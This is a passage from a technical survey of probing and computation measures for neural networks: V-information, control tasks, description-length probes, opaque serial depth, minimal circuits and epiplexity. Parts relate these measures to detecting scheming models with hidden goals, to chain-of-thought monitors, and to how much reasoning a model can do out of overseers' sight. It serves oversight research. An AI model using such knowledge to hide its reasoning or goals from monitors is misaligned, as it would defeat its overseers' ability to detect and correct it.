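H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

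I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information is the number of bits by which the input improves the best available prediction. Xu and colleagues require that a decoder can always ignore its input, as a logistic regression does when its weights are zero, so V-information can't be negative.

The loss of any decoder equals the Shannon entropy H(Y | X), which is the uncertainty that no decoder can remove, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. The KL divergence is a penalty that is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If V contains every possible function, it includes the decoder with the right probabilities, so V-entropy equals Shannon entropy and V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, even its best decoder may have some penalty.

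The same reasoning explains why computation can create V-information. Let *t* be any processing step, such as decrypting a message. A decoder that reads *t*(X) could always be replaced by one that reads X, applies *t* and then decodes. If V contains every function, it contains this combined decoder, so processing adds no V-information. If V contains only weak decoders, it may not contain the combined one, and I_V(*t*(X) → Y) can then be larger than I_V(X → Y).

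V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. For a decoder with limited time, the input of such a function contains a lot of usable information about the output, but the output contains very little about the input.

### The parity example in bits

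If V is the set of logistic regressions and the task is again to predict the parity of 64 fair coin flips, the best loss is 1 bit with or without the raw bits, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The first layer of XOR gates turns the 64 bits into 32. These are again independent fair coin flips, and the concept is now their parity, so the V-information is still 0. The same is true after each layer through the fifth, which leaves two bits. The last gate combines them into one bit that equals the answer. The best loss there is 0, so the V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

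The table compares logistic regression with two stronger sets of decoders. One is logistic regression that also receives the product of every pair of activations. The other is a network with one hidden layer of 65 ReLUs.

| Activations | Shannon information | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with products of pairs | 65 hidden ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 raw bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
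| 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, after layers 1 to 4 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 2 bits, after layer 5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 bit, after layer 6 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The products help at layer 5 because the XOR of two bits *a* and *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. With four or more bits left, each activation and each product of two activations is uncorrelated with the answer. The network performs the same 63 operations in every column, but the concept can first be read at layer 6, at layer 5 or in the raw input, depending on the decoder. Adding up V-information over the layers therefore gives a different total for each column.

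Researchers estimate these values from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. The bound typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more complex sets of decoders. Complexity matters because a probe can fit chance patterns in the examples. In the parity example, fitting 64 weights to 1,000 random inputs lowers the loss on those inputs by about 0.05 bits through chance alone, and the fitted probe then does about 0.05 bits worse than guessing on new inputs.

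### Usable information in current research

Recent studies of language models compare what the same kind of decoder can read from the raw input and from the activations, often without converting the result to bits. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches and trained linear probes on the activations to name the relation between two shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent". The probes scored between 0.678 and 0.720, while a linear classifier on the raw numbers scored 0.372. Guessing among the eight possible answers would score 0.125. Boosted decision trees, a much more flexible decoder, reached about 0.70 on the raw numbers. The information was therefore already in the input, and the language models made more of it available to a linear decoder.

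Part of this gain appears without training. Networks with the same architecture but random weights scored only 0.17 to 0.22 below the trained ones, and they still beat the linear classifier on the raw numbers. A second concept was whether the whole sketch has too few constraints, too many or the right number. Random networks scored 0.676 to 0.690 on it, and trained ones scored 0.718 to 0.739. Random nonlinear mixing can evidently make information easier to read, so a rise in V-information doesn't prove that the network learned to compute the concept during training.

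*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) makes a similar comparison using models that play games against opponents with hidden strategies. A linear predictor given only the game information in the prompt almost matched the probe on the activations for one concept, how often the opponent chose each action, which is close to a simple count. The linear predictor stayed near chance for the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which depend nonlinearly on the observations, while the probe did much better.

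Usable information can also measure how similar two networks are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) tested how well one layer's activations can be reconstructed from another's, using 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models. Every pair looked more similar when the reconstruction could use rescaling as well as rotation, and more similar again when it could use any linear map with an offset. CKA, a popular similarity score, closely tracked the version with rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937), so researchers who use CKA are implicitly choosing a set of decoders.

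Some recent work uses much stronger decoders. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses large language models as the set V and warns that training is not guaranteed to find the best decoder in so large a set. If training misses it, the measured V-entropy is too high. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies the idea to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors may get more usable information from the reasoning than from the final output, even if the reasoning contains less Shannon information.

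The measures above all need a concept to predict. Finzi and colleagues propose one that doesn't, called epiplexity. It is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, chosen from the models that an observer with limited computing power could use. Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn in the data, whereas V-information measures how readable one concept is.

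### How strong should a probe be?

A probe may predict a concept well because the activations encode it in a convenient form, or because the probe has learned to compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The 65-ReLU decoder is an extreme case, because it can compute parity from raw bits that no network has processed.

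This is the usual reason for preferring simple probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the same reason for using linear probes on current models. The study also tried nonlinear probes, which were more accurate but led to the same conclusions.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the Shannon information between a concept T and a representation R. Because a probe's loss is the true uncertainty plus a KL penalty, it can never be lower than the true uncertainty. This gives a lower bound on the information:

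I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (loss of the probe)

A better probe has a smaller penalty and gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or "found the information", because it could not have learned to predict the concept without that information.

The paper's argument leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that a perfect probe of BERT, a language model from 2018, would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

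Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, on labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the labels have 3.61 bits of entropy. The best BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best fastText probe left 0.39. BERT did slightly worse than fastText in six of the languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. Yet BERT's activations also determine which word they came from, so they must carry at least as much Shannon information about the labels as fastText's vectors do. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should work on defining ease of extraction.

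The two sides are measuring different things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes information content from ease of extraction. V-information with a very large V approximates information content, while a small V measures ease of extraction, which is the relevant quantity for schemers. If a prompt states what the developers want, a strong enough probe can find it in the raw text, but that doesn't show whether later layers of the model can easily use it. A linear probe comes closer to measuring what a later unit can read through its weights.

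A larger set of decoders isn't always better at finding information. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each, using AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The median AUC was 0.068 lower for a nonlinear kernel method than for a linear probe, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network. With so few examples, the flexible probes lost more by fitting noise than they gained by fitting real structure. Stronger probes make sense when the aim is to catch bad behaviour rather than to measure ease of readout. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, uses probes as large as a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once.

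### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang developed a test of how much a probe can do by memorising. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. These labels follow no rule, like the random table in the first example, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

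They tested this on ELMo, an early language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the sentence. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicted 97.2% of the real parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost nothing on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising the random labels.

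Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word easier to identify, so the probe can use the word itself as a shortcut to its part of speech.

A control task is supposed to isolate the probe's own ability, but this explanation implies that the score depends on how easily the activations identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that prompts the language model, instead of training a separate classifier on its activations, got 74.48% on a control task. This made it the least selective method tested, although other evidence in the same study suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is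 part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. Even so, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that choosing probes by selectivity or by Pimentel and colleagues' controls gave largely the same results for English, French and Spanish text.

Selectivity detects memorising but not computing, which is a more serious problem for the question of schemers. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that a small probe can't memorise many random labels, because its parameters can't store enough bits. The parity decoder with 65 ReLUs has 4,291 parameters. If each stores 16 bits, the decoder can hold about 69,000 bits, so it can get at most about 65% of a million coin-flip labels right. But with the right weights it gets every parity right, because parity follows a short rule. The decoder would therefore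 be highly selective on raw bits, even though it would be doing all the computation itself.

Researchers still use selectivity alongside other controls. Liang and colleagues compared each probe with an identical one trained on shuffled labels. The scores differed by 0.558 to 0.597, which rules out memorising as the main explanation of the probes' scores. They used separate tests on raw inputs and random networks to measure how much the trained models had contributed.

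### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Without a probe, each of K possible labels takes log₂ K bits. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, it takes only log₂(1/*p*) bits, but Bob then needs the probe too. Online coding lets him build it himself:

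1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its initial weights and how to train it. They divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same data and procedure, so they end up with the same probe.
4. Alice uses this probe's probabilities to encode the next block, and Bob uses them to decode it.
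5. They train again on all the labels Bob now has, and repeat until he has the whole dataset.

The total length is

L = *t*₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | activations of block *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Researchers don't need to send anything, since they can train the probes and add up the losses. Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, and each later round roughly doubled the amount that Bob had.

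A concept that is easy to read has a short code because the probe predicts it well after a few blocks. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 parity labels. If the activations are the output of the last XOR gate, the first block takes 10 bits to encode and the rest take very few. If the activations are the raw bits and the probe is a logistic regression, the total is at least about 10,000 bits, since the probe never does better than guessing.

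Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors before any processing of context, the probe got 93.7% of the real labels right and 96.3% of the random ones, so accuracy ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The online code was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. That is about 0.19 and 0.33 bits per label, compared with 5.5 bits without a probe. Across the ten probe designs they tried, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while code length gave the right order in all ten.

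They also tried a code that includes the probe's weights, sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. It gave similar results: 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random labels. Training with this code also removes units the probe doesn't need. The probe for the real labels kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random labels kept 214 and 137.

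The online code never sends any weights, but learning them still adds to its length. Voita and Titov estimate this added length as the total code length minus the loss of the final probe on the same data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this difference can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, under a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training method tends to produce. Here the trained parameters are the probe's, so the bound does not apply to the description length of the network's own computation.

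Researchers still use this method. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models of word forms encode features of individual sounds. It divides the code length without a probe by the online code length to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines online coding with control tasks on a time series model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents both kinds of code as the standard ways to compute description lengths for neural networks.

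### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Researchers can train many probes instead of choosing one, and plot their accuracy against their complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep only the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

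The ends of the frontier can be misleading. The most accurate probes mostly reveal what is in the sentence, for the reason Pimentel and Valvoda's paper gives. The simplest probes favour representations that only identify the word, because a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. In English, looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels is 86% accurate. When complexity was measured by the size of a linear probe's weights, fastText and plain word identities beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

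The authors blamed the task and proposed a harder one, in which the probe has to work out the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. They measured complexity by how well the same kind of probe could memorise shuffled answers, and summarised each frontier by its hypervolume, roughly the area under it. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random word vectors 0.39. Context now made a clear difference, though not in every language. In Marathi, BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

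*Pareto Probing* recommends showing the whole curve along with the area, because two concepts could have the same area but very different curves. For example, a tiny probe might read one concept moderately well, while the other can be read only by a large probe, but perfectly. This difference matters a lot for arguments about what later layers can easily use.

### Three things that "probe size" can mean

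One measure of ease of readout is the number of parameters in the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and their probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. Another measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels with the probe's help. A third is the number of training examples the probe needs before it predicts well.

Voita and Titov trained probes with the same architecture, which had about two million weights, on real and random labels, but the code lengths differed by a factor of almost two. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and does not penalize the number of parameters. A large probe that learns quickly can therefore have a short code.

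The three simple concepts show how much the meanings can differ. Every decoder in the table reads the raw bits. The first three decoders track which rules in their set fit the labels so far, and update after each label.

| Concept and decoder | Stored values | Bits to send 10,000 labels | Average number of examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit: choose one of 64 positions | 1 position | 6 | about 7 |
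| Parity: choose any subset of the 64 bits and take its parity | 64 yes-or-no choices | 64 | about 66 |
| Random table on 10 bits: store each answer | 1,024 answers | about 1,024 | about 7,700 to see every entry |
| Parity: 65 hidden ReLUs trained by gradient descent | 4,291 parameters | about 10,000 | no feasible number |

The random table takes about 1,024 bits but several times as many examples, because most of the later examples repeat entries the decoder has already seen. For parity, the first decoder solves a system of equations and finds the rule after about 66 examples. The second could represent the parity exactly, so its V-information is 1 bit, but gradient descent makes almost no progress towards the right weights. V-information depends only on the best decoder in the set, whereas online code length also depends on whether training finds that decoder.

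Each of these measures depends on the layer, the decoder family and the data distribution. The information that a logistic regression can read about parity rises from 0 bits to 1 between two layers, and with a different decoder the increase happens earlier. The data can have an equally large effect. If every input has at most one bit set to 1, the parity is the sum of the bits, and a logistic regression can read it from the raw input.

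A model's training data pose a similar problem for probes of its goals. If "what the developers want" and "what earns reward" have the same value on every example, a probe for one is also a probe for the other, with the same parameters, code length and learning curve. To compare how easily a decoder can read each concept, researchers need examples on which the two differ.

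## How is the computation behind a representation measured?

To measure the computation that produced the activations, researchers have to look at the network's operations and weights, because a probe's size and score describe only the decoder. They can count sequential steps, the components a behaviour needs, or the parameters an input uses. They can also weigh a program's length against its running time. These measures often give conflicting results, and most are easier to apply to a whole model than to a single concept.

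### Steps in sequence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth to ask how much reasoning a language model can do without writing any of it down. People can read a model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working on a problem, but they can't directly read its activations. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between readable points. Its definition has three steps:

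- Treat the model's whole run as one circuit, including every token that it writes and then reads again. Each gate adds, multiplies or takes the maximum of two numbers, or applies a simple function such as ReLU to one number.
- Mark the gates whose outputs people can interpret, such as the input and output tokens.
- For each marked gate, find the function that computes its value from other marked gates, and take the depth of that function. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

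The depth of a function *f* is a minimum over circuits:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* and have size polynomial in *S* of (longest path in *C*)

Here *S* is the number of parameters in the network, and "polynomial in *S*" means that the number of gates can't exceed some fixed power of *S*. The limit excludes giant lookup tables. A table for every possible 1,000-bit input, for example, is only about 1,000 levels deep but has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

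For a single network the limit is vague, because any number of gates is below some power of *S*. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a fixed cap of 10²⁶ gates, each of which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers. Allowing such gates makes little difference for a large model, but it makes the measure useless for a small concept. The gates can pack 64 bits into two numbers in five levels, and one more gate can then compute any function of them. Parity, a random table and every other function of 64 bits would therefore take at most 63 gates in six levels.

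Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the circuit that the network already provides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes 2 levels, one for multiplying the input by a weight and one for the ReLU.
- The second takes 4 levels. Each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1 level), adds the results in pairs (2 levels) and applies the ReLU (1 level).
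- The output takes 3 levels, because it has the same multiplications and additions but no ReLU.

The total is 9. The same method gives thousands of levels for Google's Gemma language models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied it to newer models, including one that writes text by repeatedly revising a block of tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Method |
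|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | By hand |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 8,978 | Automatic |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | Automatic |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | Automatic |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 | Automatic |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | Automatic |

The automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher than the hand calculations for Gemma 3, because it misses some ways to make the circuit shallower. Longer texts add little depth. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text's length adds 8 levels. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of the company's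 current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

These bounds can be loose enough to put two models in the wrong order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But in the table, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, has a higher bound than the 31B model. The difference could come from the models themselves or from shortcuts that the calculator missed.

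The problem is worse for a single concept, because the bound depends on the network's wiring and is therefore about the same for every concept that appears at the end of the same layer. A bit that the network copied unchanged from the input gets the same bound as a concept that needed every layer. Telling them apart requires a shallower circuit for the copied bit, which is easy to find, but shallower circuits are not easy to find in general.

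### The smallest circuit

In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a trained network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Its size measures how much of that network the behaviour needs, though someone might be able to design a smaller circuit for the same task. Researchers call a circuit faithful if the network's output stays close to the original when they fix all activations outside the circuit, for example at zero or at their average values.

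Researchers usually want the smallest faithful circuit, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades using a toy network with two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It has six components, and its output is the XOR of all six:

- A outputs *x*₂.
- B and C each output *x*₁.
- D and E each output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂.
- F outputs *x*₂ XOR *x*₂, which is always 0.

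B and C cancel each other, as do D and E, so the network outputs *x*₂. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the same output as the network for each of the four inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C | 3 |
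| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | A | 1 |

A common search method starts with the whole network and deletes each component whose removal doesn't change the output. In this example it deletes F and then stops with five components left, because deleting only one member of a cancelling pair changes the output. The reported size would be 5, although one component is enough.

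Checking every combination of components avoids this error but quickly becomes impossible as the number of components grows. Six components have 64 subsets. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Those heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

Hadad and colleagues show that the simple deletion method finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, since A is faithful alone but not together with B. When the condition holds, researchers can also get a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components that each share at least one member with every faithful circuit. The smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set can't be larger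 than the smallest faithful circuit, and the two are the same size if researchers know all the blocking sets. Finding that smallest set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but current solvers often succeed in practice.

Testing whether a circuit is faithful also takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of searching for circuits in image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. One tests a circuit on sampled inputs, and the other proves that the circuit stays faithful under all sufficiently small changes to the input. The search with sampling took 0.23 seconds and found circuits averaging 16.5 filters, but only 46.5% of the circuits were faithful under all those changes. The search with proofs took about 50 minutes and found circuits averaging 19.2 filters, all of them faithful under those changes. These networks are small, and current proof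 methods don't scale to frontier models.

### What finite experiments can certify

Researchers who can't prove anything about a model may still bound the chance of error. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with interchange interventions. The researchers run a model on two prompts with different answers, then copy the outputs of a few attention heads from the first run into the second. If the model switches to the first run's answer, those heads carried that answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads that make the model switch more often than a chosen threshold, such as 90% of the time.

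Showing that at most three heads suffice takes only one set of three that works, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires evidence against every single head and every pair. He and colleagues audited 223 claims of the first type in models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, allowing a 5% chance of asserting a false claim. They certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They also certified all 118 claims of the second type, using about 1,000 interventions to rule out all single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out all pairs. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on the number of heads matched, so the smallest sufficient number was established, up to the permitted error.

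The number of interventions the test needs depends on how far a circuit's success rate is from the threshold. Halving that gap requires about four times as many. The usual practice of estimating success rates on a batch of prompts and taking the answer directly from those estimates is much less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

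Models with the same behaviour can also have circuits of different sizes. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three. The measured size also depends on the success rate a circuit is required to reach. In one small recurrent network, the circuit size fell from four units to three during training when the success rate of the best three-unit set crossed 90%, although the network's accuracy was 100% before and after.

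A certified size may still leave out most of the computation. The heads that He and colleagues copied already contained the results of the model's earlier computation in that run. Two heads may be enough to carry the name of a capital to the output even if the model needed many earlier components to find it. In that case, the certified size mostly reflects how many components carry the answer to the output.

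Circuit size also doesn't identify an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights. They also cite earlier work in which larger language models needed more components to carry out the same algorithm. A bigger circuit can therefore be the same algorithm spread over more components.

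### Which parts does each input use?

A ReLU that outputs zero on some input removes its outgoing weights from the computation for that input. Once it is known which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a single linear function. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs*, use this to define transformation complexity as the entropy of the on/off patterns across inputs:

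H(Σ) = E[ −log₂ *p*(σ) ]

Here σ is the pattern for one input and *p*(σ) is how often it occurs. A network that always has the same pattern scores 0 bits, and one that uses 1,024 patterns equally often scores 10. A second version leaves out variation caused by randomness inside the network, and a third counts only the variation relevant to the output. Ren and colleagues use a statistical smoothing method to estimate all three from a sample of inputs. They also prove that the complexity of the remaining transformation falls from layer to layer, since fewer ReLUs are left to count.

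The measure describes how varied a network's responses are, but not how many steps the computation takes. A single layer whose ReLUs depend only on the number of ones can compute the parity of 64 bits with a score of at most about 4 bits. A tree of XOR gates, each built from two ReLUs, scores 48 bits for the same function because its activation pattern depends on the sum of each of the 32 pairs of inputs.

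Experiments by Ren and colleagues point to a similar problem. They trained networks of 6 to 24 layers to imitate other networks of varying depth. The deeper networks had higher transformation complexity on easy tasks, but the shallower ones usually did on harder tasks. Penalizing transformation complexity during training reduced it and narrowed the gap between training and test loss, so the networks had evidently been using more varied transformations than they needed.

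Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other direction. A separate network then estimates, for each input, how far each subcomponent can be removed without changing the model's output. Training pushes the decomposition towards four properties:

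- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the unneeded ones, partly or completely and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each subcomponent does as little as possible. Several unrelated mechanisms can add up to one subcomponent, so the method penalises those that many inputs need.

The third property rules out a trivial decomposition with a separate component for every training example, each with weights chosen to produce the right output on that example. Each input would need only one component, but the decomposition would be a lookup table and would not explain how the model works. Its components would also interfere with one another in other combinations, so the method searches for the most damaging combinations of unneeded subcomponents and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

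Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Processing a token required 205 of these on average, or 2.1%. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them contain roughly 300,000 to 800,000. Given the full list of subcomponents, specifying which 205 a token requires takes roughly another 1,400 bits.

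The reconstruction is far from perfect. The original model's loss was 2.71, but with only the needed subcomponents it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but 40.2 after 320 steps. Some of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore still matter in certain combinations, and the count of 205 may be too low.

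Even a perfect decomposition would count parameters, not operations. Bushnaq and colleagues write that a short description of the parameters used on an input is "merely a proxy" for a short description of the computation. They haven't yet explained how subcomponents interact when their outputs pass through the network's nonlinear functions, and they say that no general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists. The count would be the same for a token that uses 205 subcomponents in a long chain of dependent steps and one that uses 205 for many short tasks in parallel. The count also covers everything the model does at a token's position, so researchers have to prune the set further to study a single behaviour, such as closing a bracket.

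### Program length against running time

Other measures treat length and time as resources that can replace each other. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the two:

Kt(*x*) = min over programs *p* that output *x* of (length of *p* in bits + log₂ of the steps *p* takes)

Doubling a program's running time raises the measure as much as adding one bit to its length. The logarithm comes from a method of searching through all programs at once, in which each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. A program of length *l* that takes *t* steps therefore finishes after about 2^*l* × *t* steps of the search.

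This exchange rate gives time very little weight. In Carlsmith's example, a schemer adds 10 steps to a computation of 10,000, which would count as log₂(10,010/10,000), or about 0.0014 bits. A goal just one bit shorter would more than offset that. In the combined score from the discussion of schemers, one step would be worth about 0.00014 bits, whereas comparing percentages, as Carlsmith does, makes it worth 100 million parameters. Levin's rate describes a search through programs, so it is not evidence about how neural networks train. But the comparison shows how much the speed argument depends on the choice of exchange rate.

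Epiplexity, the measure of how much structure there is to learn in a dataset, limits running time instead of charging for it. For a random dataset *X* and a time limit *T*, Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and also generate samples, within *T* steps. They choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(*X*) ]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. For P*, the first term is called epiplexity and the second is called time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to an observer with limited time.

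This differs from Levin complexity on, for example, the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string's Levin complexity is low because a short program containing the seed can produce it quickly. But an observer who doesn't know the seed and has only polynomial time can't distinguish the string from random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as its length, while its epiplexity is close to a constant.

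They also trained language models to predict cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at every step according to the same rule about a cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits specify any of them. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
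- Under rule 30, they made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy.

Simulating any of the three rules takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, and the simulation programs are almost the same length. Epiplexity therefore doesn't measure how much work produced the data. Data can have almost no epiplexity either because it is easy to predict or because it is too hard to predict.

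Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Voita and Titov use the same calculation to separate what a probe learned from the labels it encodes, but Finzi and colleagues apply it to a whole model. The epiplexity estimate is not a strict bound. A more rigorous method encodes a second network that learns from samples generated by the first. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives a smaller value, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

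### When weights are reused

In a plain feedforward network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations. Finzi and colleagues use the same figure for processing one token. A penalty on the number of weights is therefore also a penalty on the total number of operations, but it doesn't determine depth, because the same number of weights can form one wide layer or many narrow ones.

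The number of parameters no longer tracks the amount of computation when a network reuses weights. Computing the parity of 64 bits with a tree takes 567 parameters, but a network with a loop needs only 9, because it can apply the same XOR gate 63 times. The loop performs as many gate operations as the tree, but in 63 steps instead of 6 layers. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters relative to the computation they do for each token, because they store weights that most tokens don't use. The one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has 91 billion parameters and uses 11 billion for each token.

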